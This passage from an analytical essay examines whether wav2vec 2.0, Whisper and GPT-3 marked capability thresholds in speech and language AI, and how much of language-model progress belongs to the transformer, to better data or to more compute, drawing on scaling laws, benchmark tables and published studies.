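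Telephone conversations are harder because people interrupt and correct themselves. Xiong and colleagues, at Microsoft, tested their system on Switchboard, a collection of calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and it got 5.8% of words wrong. To measure human performance, they added the same recordings to the weekly work of a professional transcription service, which got 5.9% wrong. On calls between friends and relatives, the system got 11.0% wrong and the transcribers 11.3%.

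Researchers at IBM disagreed that machines had caught up. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) reports that expert transcribers made fewer errors when asked to do a high-quality job. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017) gives that study's figure for human error as 5.1%, and attributes Microsoft's own further progress to smaller improvements in every component. This dispute took place three years before wav2vec 2.0 and was over a difference of less than one word in a hundred.

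Microsoft's result depended little on any one architecture. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, an older, plain deep network had an error rate of 13.4% on Switchboard, and three newer designs had rates between 10.3% and 11.1%. But the older network's rate fell to 10.2% when the team gave it a numerical summary of each speaker's voice and trained it with a better objective. The same changes lowered the newer designs' rates to between 8.5% and 8.9%. Most of the remaining reduction, to 5.8%, came from better language models and from combining many networks.

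Hannun plots the best error rates on LibriSpeech and Switchboard, which fell steadily through the decade. He attributes this to huge transcribed datasets, faster GPUs, and better learning algorithms and architectures. He predicts that pretraining on unlabelled audio will be pervasive in speech recognition by 2030, which suggests that it was still far from standard in 2021.

The measure of discontinuity used for AlexNet gives a much smaller jump for wav2vec 2.0. Radford and colleagues put the best error rate on LibriSpeech's clean test at about 2.5% in mid-2019, a fall of 0.8 percentage points a year since Deep Speech 2 at the end of 2015. About a year later, wav2vec 2.0 reached 1.8%, a further fall of 0.7 points, so there was no discontinuity in raw error. It was about half a year ahead of the earlier trend on the logarithmic scale and about a year and a half ahead on the reciprocal scale,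 compared with about three to six years for AlexNet on the same scales. Even these estimates attribute all of the field's progress that year to wav2vec 2.0.

Speech recognition was in mass use years before wav2vec 2.0, so wav2vec 2.0 did not make it usable for ordinary purposes in the major languages. By 2021, recognition was no longer the main obstacle to better voice assistants, which Hannun thought were held back by their poor understanding of language. A defender of the threshold claim could call the deep acoustic models of 2011 and 2012 the real threshold, but the freedom to pick a different milestone makes the claim harder to test.

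### Whisper's use of existing transcripts

OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, became one of the most widely used speech models, although it was not pretrained on unlabelled audio. Radford and colleagues collected 680,000 hours of recordings that already had transcripts on the internet. Many transcripts were poor, and some came from other speech recognisers, so the team wrote filters to remove the worst. This approach, called weak supervision, uses less reliable labels to get far more of them.

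The team chose an off-the-shelf transformer so that a new architecture could not explain the results. They compared Whisper with a version of wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, this time without a separate language model. Both got 2.7% of words wrong on LibriSpeech's clean test. On 13 other English test sets, Whisper's average word error rate was 12.8% and wav2vec 2.0's was 29.3%.

On Switchboard's phone calls, wav2vec 2.0 had a word error rate of 28.3%, nearly five times that of Microsoft's specialised system from 2016. A developer could have done much better by fine-tuning it on phone calls instead of audiobooks, but that requires transcribed calls and, as Radford and colleagues note, can require a skilled practitioner. Whisper works without fine-tuning, which made it more useful to people who just wanted a transcript. On 25 varied recordings, its error rate was within a fraction of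 a percentage point of professional human transcribers' error rate.

More transcribed audio improved Whisper without any obvious threshold. Radford and colleagues trained a medium-sized version on different amounts of data and tested it on 12 English datasets:

| Hours of training data | Average word error rate |
|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% |
| 6,811 | 19.6% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% |
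| 681,070 | 9.9% |

The first doubling of the data removed about a third of the errors, while the final increase, more than twelvefold, removed less than a tenth. If a job requires an error rate below 15%, this model became usable for it between 7,000 and 14,000 hours of data, but nothing special happened to the model in that range.

Usability still depends on who is speaking. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* describes a new open model for children's speech that makes about half as many errors as the leading open alternatives. Its word error rate is 5% for children aged 12 and over, 11% at ages five to seven, and 31% at ages three and four. A school could use it to take dictation from teenagers, but it would make too many errors to be useful in a nursery.

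### Languages with few transcripts

English had plenty of transcribed speech by 2020, but most of the world's 7,000 or so languages had almost none. The need for transcripts was a separate barrier for their speakers, and wav2vec 2.0 lowered it. In their announcement, Zhou and colleagues said the model opened the door to recognition in many more languages, dialects and settings. Lowering that barrier is a much better reason to call wav2vec 2.0 a threshold than anything in its English results.

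Whisper's results show how high the barrier was. Comparing languages, Radford and colleagues found that the word error rate halved for every sixteenfold increase in transcribed training data. If $W$ is the word error rate and $H$ the number of hours, this means

$$W \propto H^{-1/4}$$

A speech recognizer with a 40% error rate after training on ten hours of transcribed speech would need 2,560 hours to reach 10%. Few small languages could ever have that much transcribed speech, so a method that learns from untranscribed speech could make a very large difference for their speakers.

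Meta enlarged wav2vec 2.0 over several years. It trained its 2023 MMS models on about 500,000 hours of unlabelled speech and 45,000 hours of transcribed religious readings in 1,107 languages. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Low-Resource Sinhala* (2026), MMS's average word error rate was less than half of Whisper's on the 54 languages in one benchmark that both models support. Omnilingual ASR followed in November 2025. Its largest version has about 20 times as many parameters as the original wav2vec 2.0, and Meta pretrained it on 4.3 million hours of speech. It covers more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no earlier recogniser had supported.

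Keren and colleagues treat a character error rate of 10% as a rough standard of quality. Whether a language meets it depends heavily on how much transcribed speech it has:

| Transcribed speech | Languages | Languages that meet the standard |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 236 (95%) |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 841 (95%) |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 195 (36%) |

Ten hours is far less than the thousands that recognisers once needed, but the 36% shows that transcripts still matter. Meta also had to pay native speakers to record and transcribe 3,350 hours in 348 languages, roughly ten hours per language. For languages with no training data, the team built a version that takes a few transcribed examples along with each recording. On 32 languages left out of training, its character error rate with ten examples was 14.4%, compared with 26.3% for the best version without examples.

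The 95% figures probably overstate the system's accuracy, since a large share of the test recordings are clear readings of scripture by a handful of speakers. One version of the model had a character error rate of 2.9% on those readings but 20.3% on Meta's newly commissioned recordings, which have more varied speakers and conditions. Some of that gap comes from the rarer languages in the second set. Even so, the system can pass the test for a language on scripture readings and still be far from usable for phone calls in that language.

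If wav2vec 2.0 was a threshold for these languages, other methods should have done much worse. Keren and colleagues compare three systems on FLEURS, a benchmark of read sentences in 102 languages:

| System | Pretraining | Average character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google's USM (2023) | a different method, 12 million hours | 6.5% |
| Meta's MMS (2023) | wav2vec 2.0, 500,000 hours | 6.3% |
| Omnilingual ASR (2025) | wav2vec 2.0, 4.3 million hours | 6.1% |

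Google's USM used a different encoder and pretraining method, yet it came within half a percentage point of the others. This is only partly independent evidence, because USM's pretraining also masks speech and trains a network to predict the missing units. Even so, it suggests that without wav2vec 2.0 the field would have reached similar accuracy in these languages within about three years. Whisper is much less accurate overall, with an average character error rate of 22.6% on the 81 benchmark languages it supports, against 5.6% for Omnilingual ASR. But it does slightly better on eight European languages with plenty of transcribed speech, at 2.0% against 2.4%.

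Much of Whisper's weakness was easy to fix. *BuzzASR* (Singh, Yadavalli et al., 2026) fine-tuned a separate copy of Whisper for each of 102 languages, using at most 100 hours of transcribed speech per language and often only about ten. The median character error rate fell from 15.5% to 7.6%. The gains were largest where Whisper had been weakest, with more than a sixfold reduction for Amharic, Maltese and Sorani Kurdish. So training on other languages' transcripts can also reduce the number of transcripts a new language needs.

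The training recipe of wav2vec 2.0 has lasted better than its architecture. *SraVaani 1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recogniser for 65 Indian languages and dialects that uses the same kind of contrastive loss, but takes a spectrogram instead of the raw waveform as input, has a newer type of encoder, and has no quantiser. The team pretrained it on about 31,000 hours of untranscribed speech, then fine-tuned it on a similar amount of transcribed speech. They still call the supply of transcripts "the binding constraint on accuracy", and 24 of their languages have less than an hour of transcribed speech each.

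Widely spoken languages are much further ahead. Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5*, released on December 3, 2026, has an average word error rate of 4.5% across 64 languages on FLEURS and costs ten cents per hour of audio. It supports 65 languages. Omnilingual ASR covers about 25 times as many, but it came five years after the original wav2vec 2.0 and relied on larger models, more audio and paid recording work.

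### Other kinds of audio

Audio also includes synthetic speech, music and everyday sounds, which improved at different times. Computer voices became much more natural in 2016 with DeepMind's WaveNet, which generates a waveform one audio sample at a time. Programs that recognise sounds such as sirens and barking dogs improved after Google released AudioSet, a collection of about two million labelled clips, in 2017. OpenAI's Jukebox could generate rough songs with singing in April 2020, and Suno and Udio brought far more polished ones to the public in 2023 and 2024. Of these advances, only Suno and Udio came after wav2vec 2.0. A forecaster could defend almost any year from 2011 to 2024 as the single date when audio became usable.

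## Language: which threshold GPT-3 crossed

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, a few weeks before wav2vec 2.0. Language, like audio, has several plausible dates for its threshold. GPT-3 is an odd choice if a new architecture caused the threshold, because its design is almost the same as GPT-2's.

### How GPT-3 works

GPT-3 predicts text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and 100 tokens make about 70 words of English. At each position $t$ in a text, the network sees the tokens so far and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training lowers the average loss

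$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next. To write, a program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

GPT-3 is a transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its layers use attention, which weights each earlier token by how relevant it looks and then mixes in information from the tokens with the highest weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) write in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that they used the same architecture as GPT-2, except that attention in alternate layers covers only a band of nearby tokens.

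The other differences were in scale. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, while GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a discussion among researchers, calls the two models "functionally similar". The participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's new abilities came just from a larger model and more data.

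The most important of these abilities was few-shot learning. A user could put 10 to 100 labelled examples in the prompt, the text that the model continues, instead of fine-tuning the model on thousands. If the prompt contains pairs of English and French sentences and ends with an English one, the most likely continuation is its French translation.

GPT-2 could do a little of this, but badly. It correctly answered only 4% of the questions in one collection of real search queries, while GPT-3 answered 30% after seeing examples. Examples could even make smaller models less accurate. LAMBADA, a benchmark that tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, is hard partly because the passage doesn't indicate that one word must finish the sentence. Fill-in-the-blank examples supplied that information and raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76% to 86%, but they lowered the accuracy of a 125-million-parameter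 version from 43% to 22%.

### Scores at eight sizes

That small version was one of eight models that Brown and colleagues trained with the same kind of design and the same amount of text, so comparing them isolates the effect of size unusually well. The table uses the few-shot scores in the appendix of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The second column shows the average score on 25 established language benchmarks, which cover skills such as trivia, reading comprehension and common sense. The third shows the average on ten arithmetic tests.

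| Parameters | Language benchmarks | Arithmetic tests | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 39.4% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 350 million | 44.8% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| 760 million | 48.5% | 1.3% | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 50.7% | 1.7% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| 2.7 billion | 55.2% | 2.8% | 8.9% | 0.8% |
| 6.7 billion | 56.6% | 4.1% | 11.9% | 0.9% |
| 13 billion | 59.2% | 14.3% | 55.5% | 8.4% |
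| 175 billion | 65.0% | 49.6% | 100% | 80.4% |

The language average rises smoothly with model size. Each doubling in size added about three percentage points up to 13 billion parameters and about one and a half after that, so the largest model was, if anything, slightly below the earlier trend. Brown and colleagues' own average of 42 benchmarks, which includes arithmetic, also rises steadily when the prompt contains no examples, and faster when it contains many.

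The loss was smoother still. Across the eight models it stayed close to the scaling law

$$L = 2.57\,C^{-0.048}$$

where $C$ is training compute in petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work for a machine that does $10^{15}$ operations a second). GPT-3 took 3,640 of these, almost 14 times as many as the 13-billion-parameter model. The formula turns that into a 12% lower loss.

Arithmetic looks very different. The six smallest models could do almost no three-digit addition, and then accuracy rose from 8% to 80% between one model size and the next. Memorisation cannot explain much of this, because Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 addition problems and found only 17. GPT-3 also made mistakes that a child might make, such as not carrying a one.

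GPT-3 is almost 14 times as large as the next-largest model, while most of the others are only two or three times as large as the one before. If OpenAI had also trained models of 25, 50 and 100 billion parameters, accuracy on three-digit addition might have risen by about 20 percentage points at each doubling, which is still fast but less abrupt. Researchers also dispute whether such rises partly reflect strict scoring, which gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit.

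The arithmetic tests also did not all improve at one size. The biggest improvement in two-digit addition came between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters when the prompt had no examples, but between 6.7 billion and 13 billion when it had one. Accuracy on five-digit addition was still below 10% in the largest model, and none of the eight models could reverse the letters of a word. If GPT-3 crossed a capability threshold, the threshold was different for each task and could change with the prompt.

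LAMBADA scores give a rough estimate of how many years GPT-3 was ahead of the trend. The best earlier score, 68.0%, came in February 2020 from Microsoft's Turing-NLG, a model with 17 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model had scored only 1.5 points lower about five months before. At that pace, GPT-3 was about two years ahead without examples in the prompt and nearly five years ahead with them. The second figure is similar to AlexNet's, but a trend based on two models five months apart is very weak evidence. Most of the difference between the two estimates also comes from the prompt. With examples, even the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 78%, ten points more than Turing-NLG, which had about six times as many parameters.

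The models' writing became more convincing more gradually as they grew. Brown and colleagues asked about 80 people per model to tell real news articles of around 200 words from generated ones. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. People were right 76% of the time for the smallest model and 52% for GPT-3, the largest. They were right 55% of the time for the second-largest, which has 13 billion parameters, so its articles were almost as convincing as GPT-3's.

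### From the first API to ChatGPT

OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to businesses within two weeks of publishing the paper. Vanian (2020) reported in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* that this was the company's first commercial product. It was an API, which lets a developer's program send text to the model and receive the continuation. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* lists early testers including Reddit, the study app Quizlet, the legal research company Casetext and Replika, which makes a chatbot companion.

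In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft and said it had received tens of thousands of applications for the API (OpenAI, 2020). By March 2021, nine months after the API launched, more than 300 apps used the model and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). This is decent evidence for the third premise, that the jump made the modality usable.

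Language technology was already widely used before GPT-3. Google had added neural networks to its translation service in 2016 and a transformer called BERT to its search engine in 2019. In 2020, a specialised model was often still the better choice for a single well-defined task. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 and the best fine-tuned model scored 89.0. GPT-3 was most useful for jobs that were too varied or too small to justify collecting thousands of training examples.

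GPT-3 was also awkward to use because it continued whatever text it was given, even if that text was an instruction. When OpenAI's researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it replied with more ideas for stories. A user could often avoid this with a carefully written prompt, but most people would not have known how to write one.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, dealt with this problem through further training. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to thousands of requests, many of them from OpenAI's customers. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each request, and the team trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict the rankings. It gives each answer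 a score $r$, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers got higher scores. They called the result InstructGPT, and it did write the story about the frog.

Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to help it follow instructions. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. All these models had the same architecture. Raters who had supplied no training data also preferred InstructGPT, and the preference held on requests that customers had originally written for GPT-3.

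On a test of truthfulness, the small model did slightly worse than an untuned model of its own size. But its comparison with the 175-billion-parameter model shows that parameter count alone predicts usefulness poorly. If a language model needed that many parameters to be worth using, a different training recipe should not have been able to make up for having 1.3 billion.

Much of the improvement also did not show up on standard benchmarks. In its basic form, the new training lowered scores on several tests of reading and translation, though mixing in some of the original training reversed most of the loss. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of benchmark tasks rewritten as instructions. Raters preferred InstructGPT to these versions almost 80% of the time. This is probably because about 57% of customers' requests were for writing and brainstorming, and only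 about 18% were for the question answering and classification that benchmarks tend to test.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It used a successor to GPT-3, trained on human feedback in a similar way, and anyone could use it for free on a web page. It had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million by October 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all.

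### Six candidates for the threshold

A forecaster who wants a single date for language can choose from at least six.

| Candidate | What changed | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Architecture | Efficient training on far more text, at first for translation |
| GPT-2 (2019) | Size and data | Several coherent paragraphs, and weak attempts at tasks without fine-tuning |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Size and data | New tasks from a few examples in the prompt |
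| Instruction tuning (2022) | Training recipe | Useful replies to plain requests |
| ChatGPT (2022) | Interface and access | Everyday use by people who cannot program |
| Reasoning training (from 2024) | Training recipe | Long problems in mathematics and programming |

Of the possible thresholds, only the transformer was a new architecture. Choosing it would support the second premise, that one architecture caused the jump, if its measured advantage over earlier networks is large enough. But the transformer came three years before GPT-3 and five before ChatGPT, and in that time developers made models a hundred times larger and adopted a new training method. A forecaster who identified the right architecture in 2017 would still have known little about when the public would start using it.

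The last candidate is step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of writing prompts. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the prompt show the steps of a solution as well as the answer. Even adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer helped large models solve problems they would otherwise get wrong. OpenAI and other companies later used reinforcement learning to train models to reason this way without being asked, starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. For anyone who wants a program to prove theorems or write software, step-by-step reasoning is a better candidate for the threshold than GPT-3.

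### The case for GPT-3

The writer Gwern Branwen makes the best-known argument for GPT-3's importance in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Branwen argues that simple networks acquire increasingly sophisticated abilities if developers just make them larger and train them on more data, because those abilities are the easiest way to keep lowering the loss.

Branwen explains this by following a network through training. A program that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits to correct each guess. Learning which letters are common cuts this to about 5 bits, and learning to spell cuts it to 3 or 4. Learning grammar and associations between words cuts it to about 2, where sentences start to make sense. People need roughly 0.7, and to close that gap the network has to learn whatever else helps people predict text, including facts, logic and other people's motives.

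These later lessons barely affect the loss. Branwen estimates that always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", rather than guessing, would lower a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice the difference. The loss can therefore fall smoothly while a model's abilities change a lot. This fits GPT-3's results, where a 12% fall in predicted loss came with a tenfold rise in accuracy on three-digit addition.

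Branwen also suggests why an ability might appear suddenly. A small network can lower its loss by memorising individual sums, but the internet contains too many sums for this to work for long. With enough data, a general method of adding becomes the simpler solution, and the network switches to it. The ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt might arise in the same way, and GPT-2 may have been too small or too briefly trained to develop it. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) also says that GPT-2 mostly lacked this ability. The 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 was about the size of GPT-2 and had GPT-3's training data, yet it got only 1.7% on arithmetic, so better data without greater size was not enough.

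The switch from memorising to calculating is still a conjecture, since a table of scores cannot show which method a network uses. Branwen also overstates the fall in loss, claiming that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's. That claim compares a figure in bits (base-2 logarithms) with one in natural logarithms. In the same units, the loss fell by about a quarter, though the two losses were measured on different texts.

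Even if Branwen is entirely right, the argument supports a threshold of scale and counts against one of architecture. Branwen calls GPT-3's design "magnificently obsolete" and says that recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time, would probably have worked too, but cost more. In Branwen's view, the field had mainly lacked the willingness to spend a few million dollars on training.

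Ilya Sutskever had helped build AlexNet and was OpenAI's chief scientist by the end of 2020, when he wrote in a short article, *Ilya Sutskever*, that the year was "the first in which general-purpose models became economically useful". "General-purpose" excludes translation, search and other products that used specialised models. Sutskever had an obvious interest in the claim, but the 300 apps that followed support it.

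Sutskever wanted a model whose output people would not have to check or edit, and he wrote in the same article that GPT-3 was not yet that reliable. He proposed fixing this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used to train InstructGPT. On his account, GPT-3 had passed the deployment threshold only for jobs where a person reads the output before using it.

### The case against

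Some readers doubted that GPT-3 was different in kind from GPT-2. A LessWrong essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. It pointed out that GPT-2 already produced text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but it expected models to stay weak at such reasoning and little to come of it. That forecast was badly wrong, since language models now solve research problems in mathematics. But this doesn't show that GPT-3 was the turning point, because much of the improvement in reasoning came later and from other training methods.

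GPT-3 also does poorly on the earlier test for the gradual view, which asks whether language would have reached its main uses within a couple of years without one particular design. GPT-3's design was hardly new, and its lead in size was real but short. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, from 2022, Branwen notes that several organisations had already built their own equivalents and that DeepMind and Google had made scaling a priority. Some of these organisations were copying OpenAI and would probably have started later without GPT-3. Still, models had grown from about 100 million parameters to 17 billion in the two years before GPT-3, and Microsoft, Google and Nvidia had all taken part.

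Branwen's forecasts show that a correct view of capability can reveal little about deployment. In the 2022 essay, Branwen correctly predicted that scaling would continue, but also expected the largest technology companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT came out about six months later, and its success pushed those companies into releasing rivals. Branwen later called the prediction about public access the essay's most important mistake, and added that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had realised how popular a somewhat better InstructGPT with a convenient web page would be.

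## How much of the progress belongs to one architecture

The transformer's share of the credit for progress in language depends on how much more compute an older design would have needed to match it.

### Compute-equivalent gain

This factor, the compute-equivalent gain, can change with the compute budget $C$, so it is a function, $f(C)$. The old method with compute $C$ performs exactly as well as the new method with compute $C/f(C)$.

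Suppose both methods follow scaling laws with the same irreducible loss, the part that no amount of compute removes. The rest of the loss is $aC^{-\alpha}$ for the old method and $bC^{-\beta}$ for the new one. The two models match when

$$aC^{-\alpha} = b\left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{-\beta} = bC^{-\beta}f^{\beta}$$

Dividing both sides by $bC^{-\beta}$ and taking the $\beta$-th root gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

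If the exponents are equal, the gain does not depend on $C$. For example, if both exponents are 0.05 and $a$ is 10% larger than $b$, the gain is $1.1^{20}$, or about 6.7. A small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute because loss falls so slowly as compute grows.

If the new method has the larger exponent, its curve is steeper and the gain grows smoothly with compute. Raising $\beta$ to 0.06 in the same example makes the gain proportional to $C^{1/6}$, so a million times more compute makes the gain ten times larger.

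The gain also depends on whose budget is $C$. If the new method has budget $C$, the old one needs $g(C)$ times as much to match it, where

$$g(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,\beta/\alpha-1}$$

With equal exponents, $f$ and $g$ are the same number. If the new method is ahead and has the steeper curve, $g$ is larger, because it comes from comparing the methods at a lower loss, where the new one is further ahead.

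### The transformer and the LSTM

Before the transformer, the leading design for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that keeps a running summary of the text it processes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs and tested many of the later improvements.

The first experiments were ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Each one undid a single improvement and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

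| Improvement | Gain | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87× | Architecture |
| Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each parameter | 1.67× | Training recipe |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to mark the order of tokens | 1.44× | Architecture |
| SwiGLU, a newer activation function | 1.17× | Architecture |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05× | Training recipe |

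The improvements produce a smaller gain together than their individual gains multiplied would predict. Removing four of them at once reduced efficiency by a factor of 1.33, compared with a predicted 3.55. Going all the way back to an LSTM reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with a predicted 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues compare removing a single improvement to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a real Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, which would make the engine seem more important than it was.

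Most of the 7.9× came from switching from the LSTM to a 2017-style transformer. Later improvements contributed 1.33×, which leaves about 6× for the switch.

The team then trained each design at many sizes on the same collection of web pages, searching for good learning rates each time. The transformers had up to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs up to 20.5 million. With an irreducible loss of 1.9, the best runs fitted these curves:

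| Design | Constant ($a$ or $b$) | Exponent ($\alpha$ or $\beta$) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer, 2017 style | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Transformer, modern | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The switch to the transformer made the curve much steeper, and the improvements since 2017 have hardly changed its slope. By the formulas above, the transformer's gain over the LSTM should keep growing with compute, while the gain from the later improvements should stay roughly constant.

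To estimate the gain for full-sized models, Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, the 2023 trend value for notable models. An LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much compute to match a 2017-style transformer with that budget (1,400 times using the rounded constants in the table). If the LSTM had that budget instead, the gain would be only about 230×, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice between $f$ and $g$.

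A factor of 3.7 in the 1,300× gain came from dividing compute better between a model's size and its data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most extra compute for larger models. At the 2023 compute budget, their rule gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens of text. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that size and data should grow together, which gives roughly 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. The remaining factor of 352 came from replacing LSTMs with transformers that followed Kaplan's rule. Other improvements bring the total to about 3,360×.

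Successive gains multiply, so their shares have to come from logarithms:

$$\frac{\log 352}{\log 3360} = 72\% \qquad \frac{\log(352 \times 3.7)}{\log 3360} = 88\%$$

The transformer accounts for 72% of the gain from better methods, and together with rebalancing it accounts for 88%. These figures come from a 2026 revision of the paper. The November 2025 version had a total of 6,930×, about twice the revised total, but almost the same combined share, 89%.

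The 352× figure is extrapolated from much smaller experiments. The LSTM runs used up to roughly $10^{17}$ operations, and an LSTM that matched the 2023 transformer would need about $2 \times 10^{25}$, over a hundred million times more. Over that range, small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in each direction, keeping the loss at $10^{16}$ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×.

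The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. It had a single layer and mostly followed a recipe from 2017. Two layers did worse at every size, but researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slopes. They also cite a 2022 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that error falls with more data at about the same rate in transformers as in designs that mix in LSTM layers. On the other hand, the training passages were only 128 tokens long, or about 90 words, and the transformer's ability to use much earlier text should help more in longer passages.

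### An earlier estimate of one fifth

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) had given the transformer a much smaller share. Ho and colleagues fitted a scaling law to the published scores of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, without training any networks themselves, and added terms for the year and for whether a model was a transformer.

Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 22,000× over nine years. The transformer contributed a gain of 7.2×, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3× to 45.7×. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 20% of the total, or nearly two years of progress in methods. They raised the transformer's gain to 9.6× and its share to 23% in the version they presented at the NeurIPS conference.

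Gundlach and colleagues compare their results with a different figure, a 60× gain for the transformer, which they attribute to Ho's team. Both versions of Ho's paper mention 61×, but as an earlier result by other researchers, who compared a transformer with a 2014 network on English-to-French translation. Gundlach and colleagues probably attributed that result to the wrong team.

The real gap is between about 7× and 352×. Differing estimates of total progress explain little of it, since 352× would still be 59% of Ho's 22,000× on a log scale. Most of it comes from the shape of the loss curves. In the main analysis by Ho and colleagues, using a transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage at every size. The curves with and without a transformer are therefore almost equally steep, and the gain rises only 9%, from 6.6× at $10^{22}$ operations to 7.2× at $10^{25}$. With the exponents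 that Gundlach and colleagues measured, the same thousandfold increase in compute would raise the gain almost tenfold.

Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the slopes could change over time. These fitted the data nearly as well as the main version, so the published scores were not enough to determine which was right. Transformers also arrived just as compute budgets were rising quickly, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

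Anson Ho, the study's first author, has since accepted part of the newer account. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho writes that better data and a few changes that work best at large scale may explain most of the measured gains. But Ho also says that Gundlach's team is "heroically extrapolating" and that their result is not conclusive. The evidence from controlled experiments that the transformer's gain grows with scale is stronger than the evidence from published scores that it stays constant. The 7× figure is therefore probably too low for large models, while 352× could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

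By either study's estimate, the transformer does not account for most of the overall progress in language models, because compute grew too. Ho and colleagues estimate that training budgets rose about a millionfold over the same nine years. Multiplied by their 22,000× efficiency gain, that is equivalent to 22 billion times more compute. On a log scale, the transformer's share of this is 8% if its gain was 7.2× and about 25% if it was 352×.

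They also used Shapley values, which average the effect of adding each factor over every possible order, to calculate how much each factor contributed to the improvement from one model to another. From a 2016 LSTM to a 2018 transformer, 79% of the improvement came from more parameters. From that transformer to GPT-3, 93% came from more parameters and data, and 7% from better methods.

### The contribution of better data

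Gundlach's figures still leave a factor of 6.5 in Ho's total unexplained. Better training data could account for much of it, because Ho's method cannot distinguish gains from cleaner text from gains from a network that learns more from the same text. Beren Millidge argues for this explanation in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and describes 2022 to 2024 as a period of mostly scaling up models and data. Millidge also attributes the recent success of reinforcement learning partly to better data, since a model has to get some answers right before rewards can improve it.

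In September 2026, Patel and Han published a direct test, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model design, with its optimiser and other settings, and one public collection of text. They trained new models with combinations of the two, using up to $10^{19}$ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text gave a gain of 12×, while replacing the 2019 design and settings with those from 2025 gave 3.7×.

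On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the separate gains came from data. But the gains overlap, so using the newest text and the newest design together gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, while multiplying the separate gains would give 44×.

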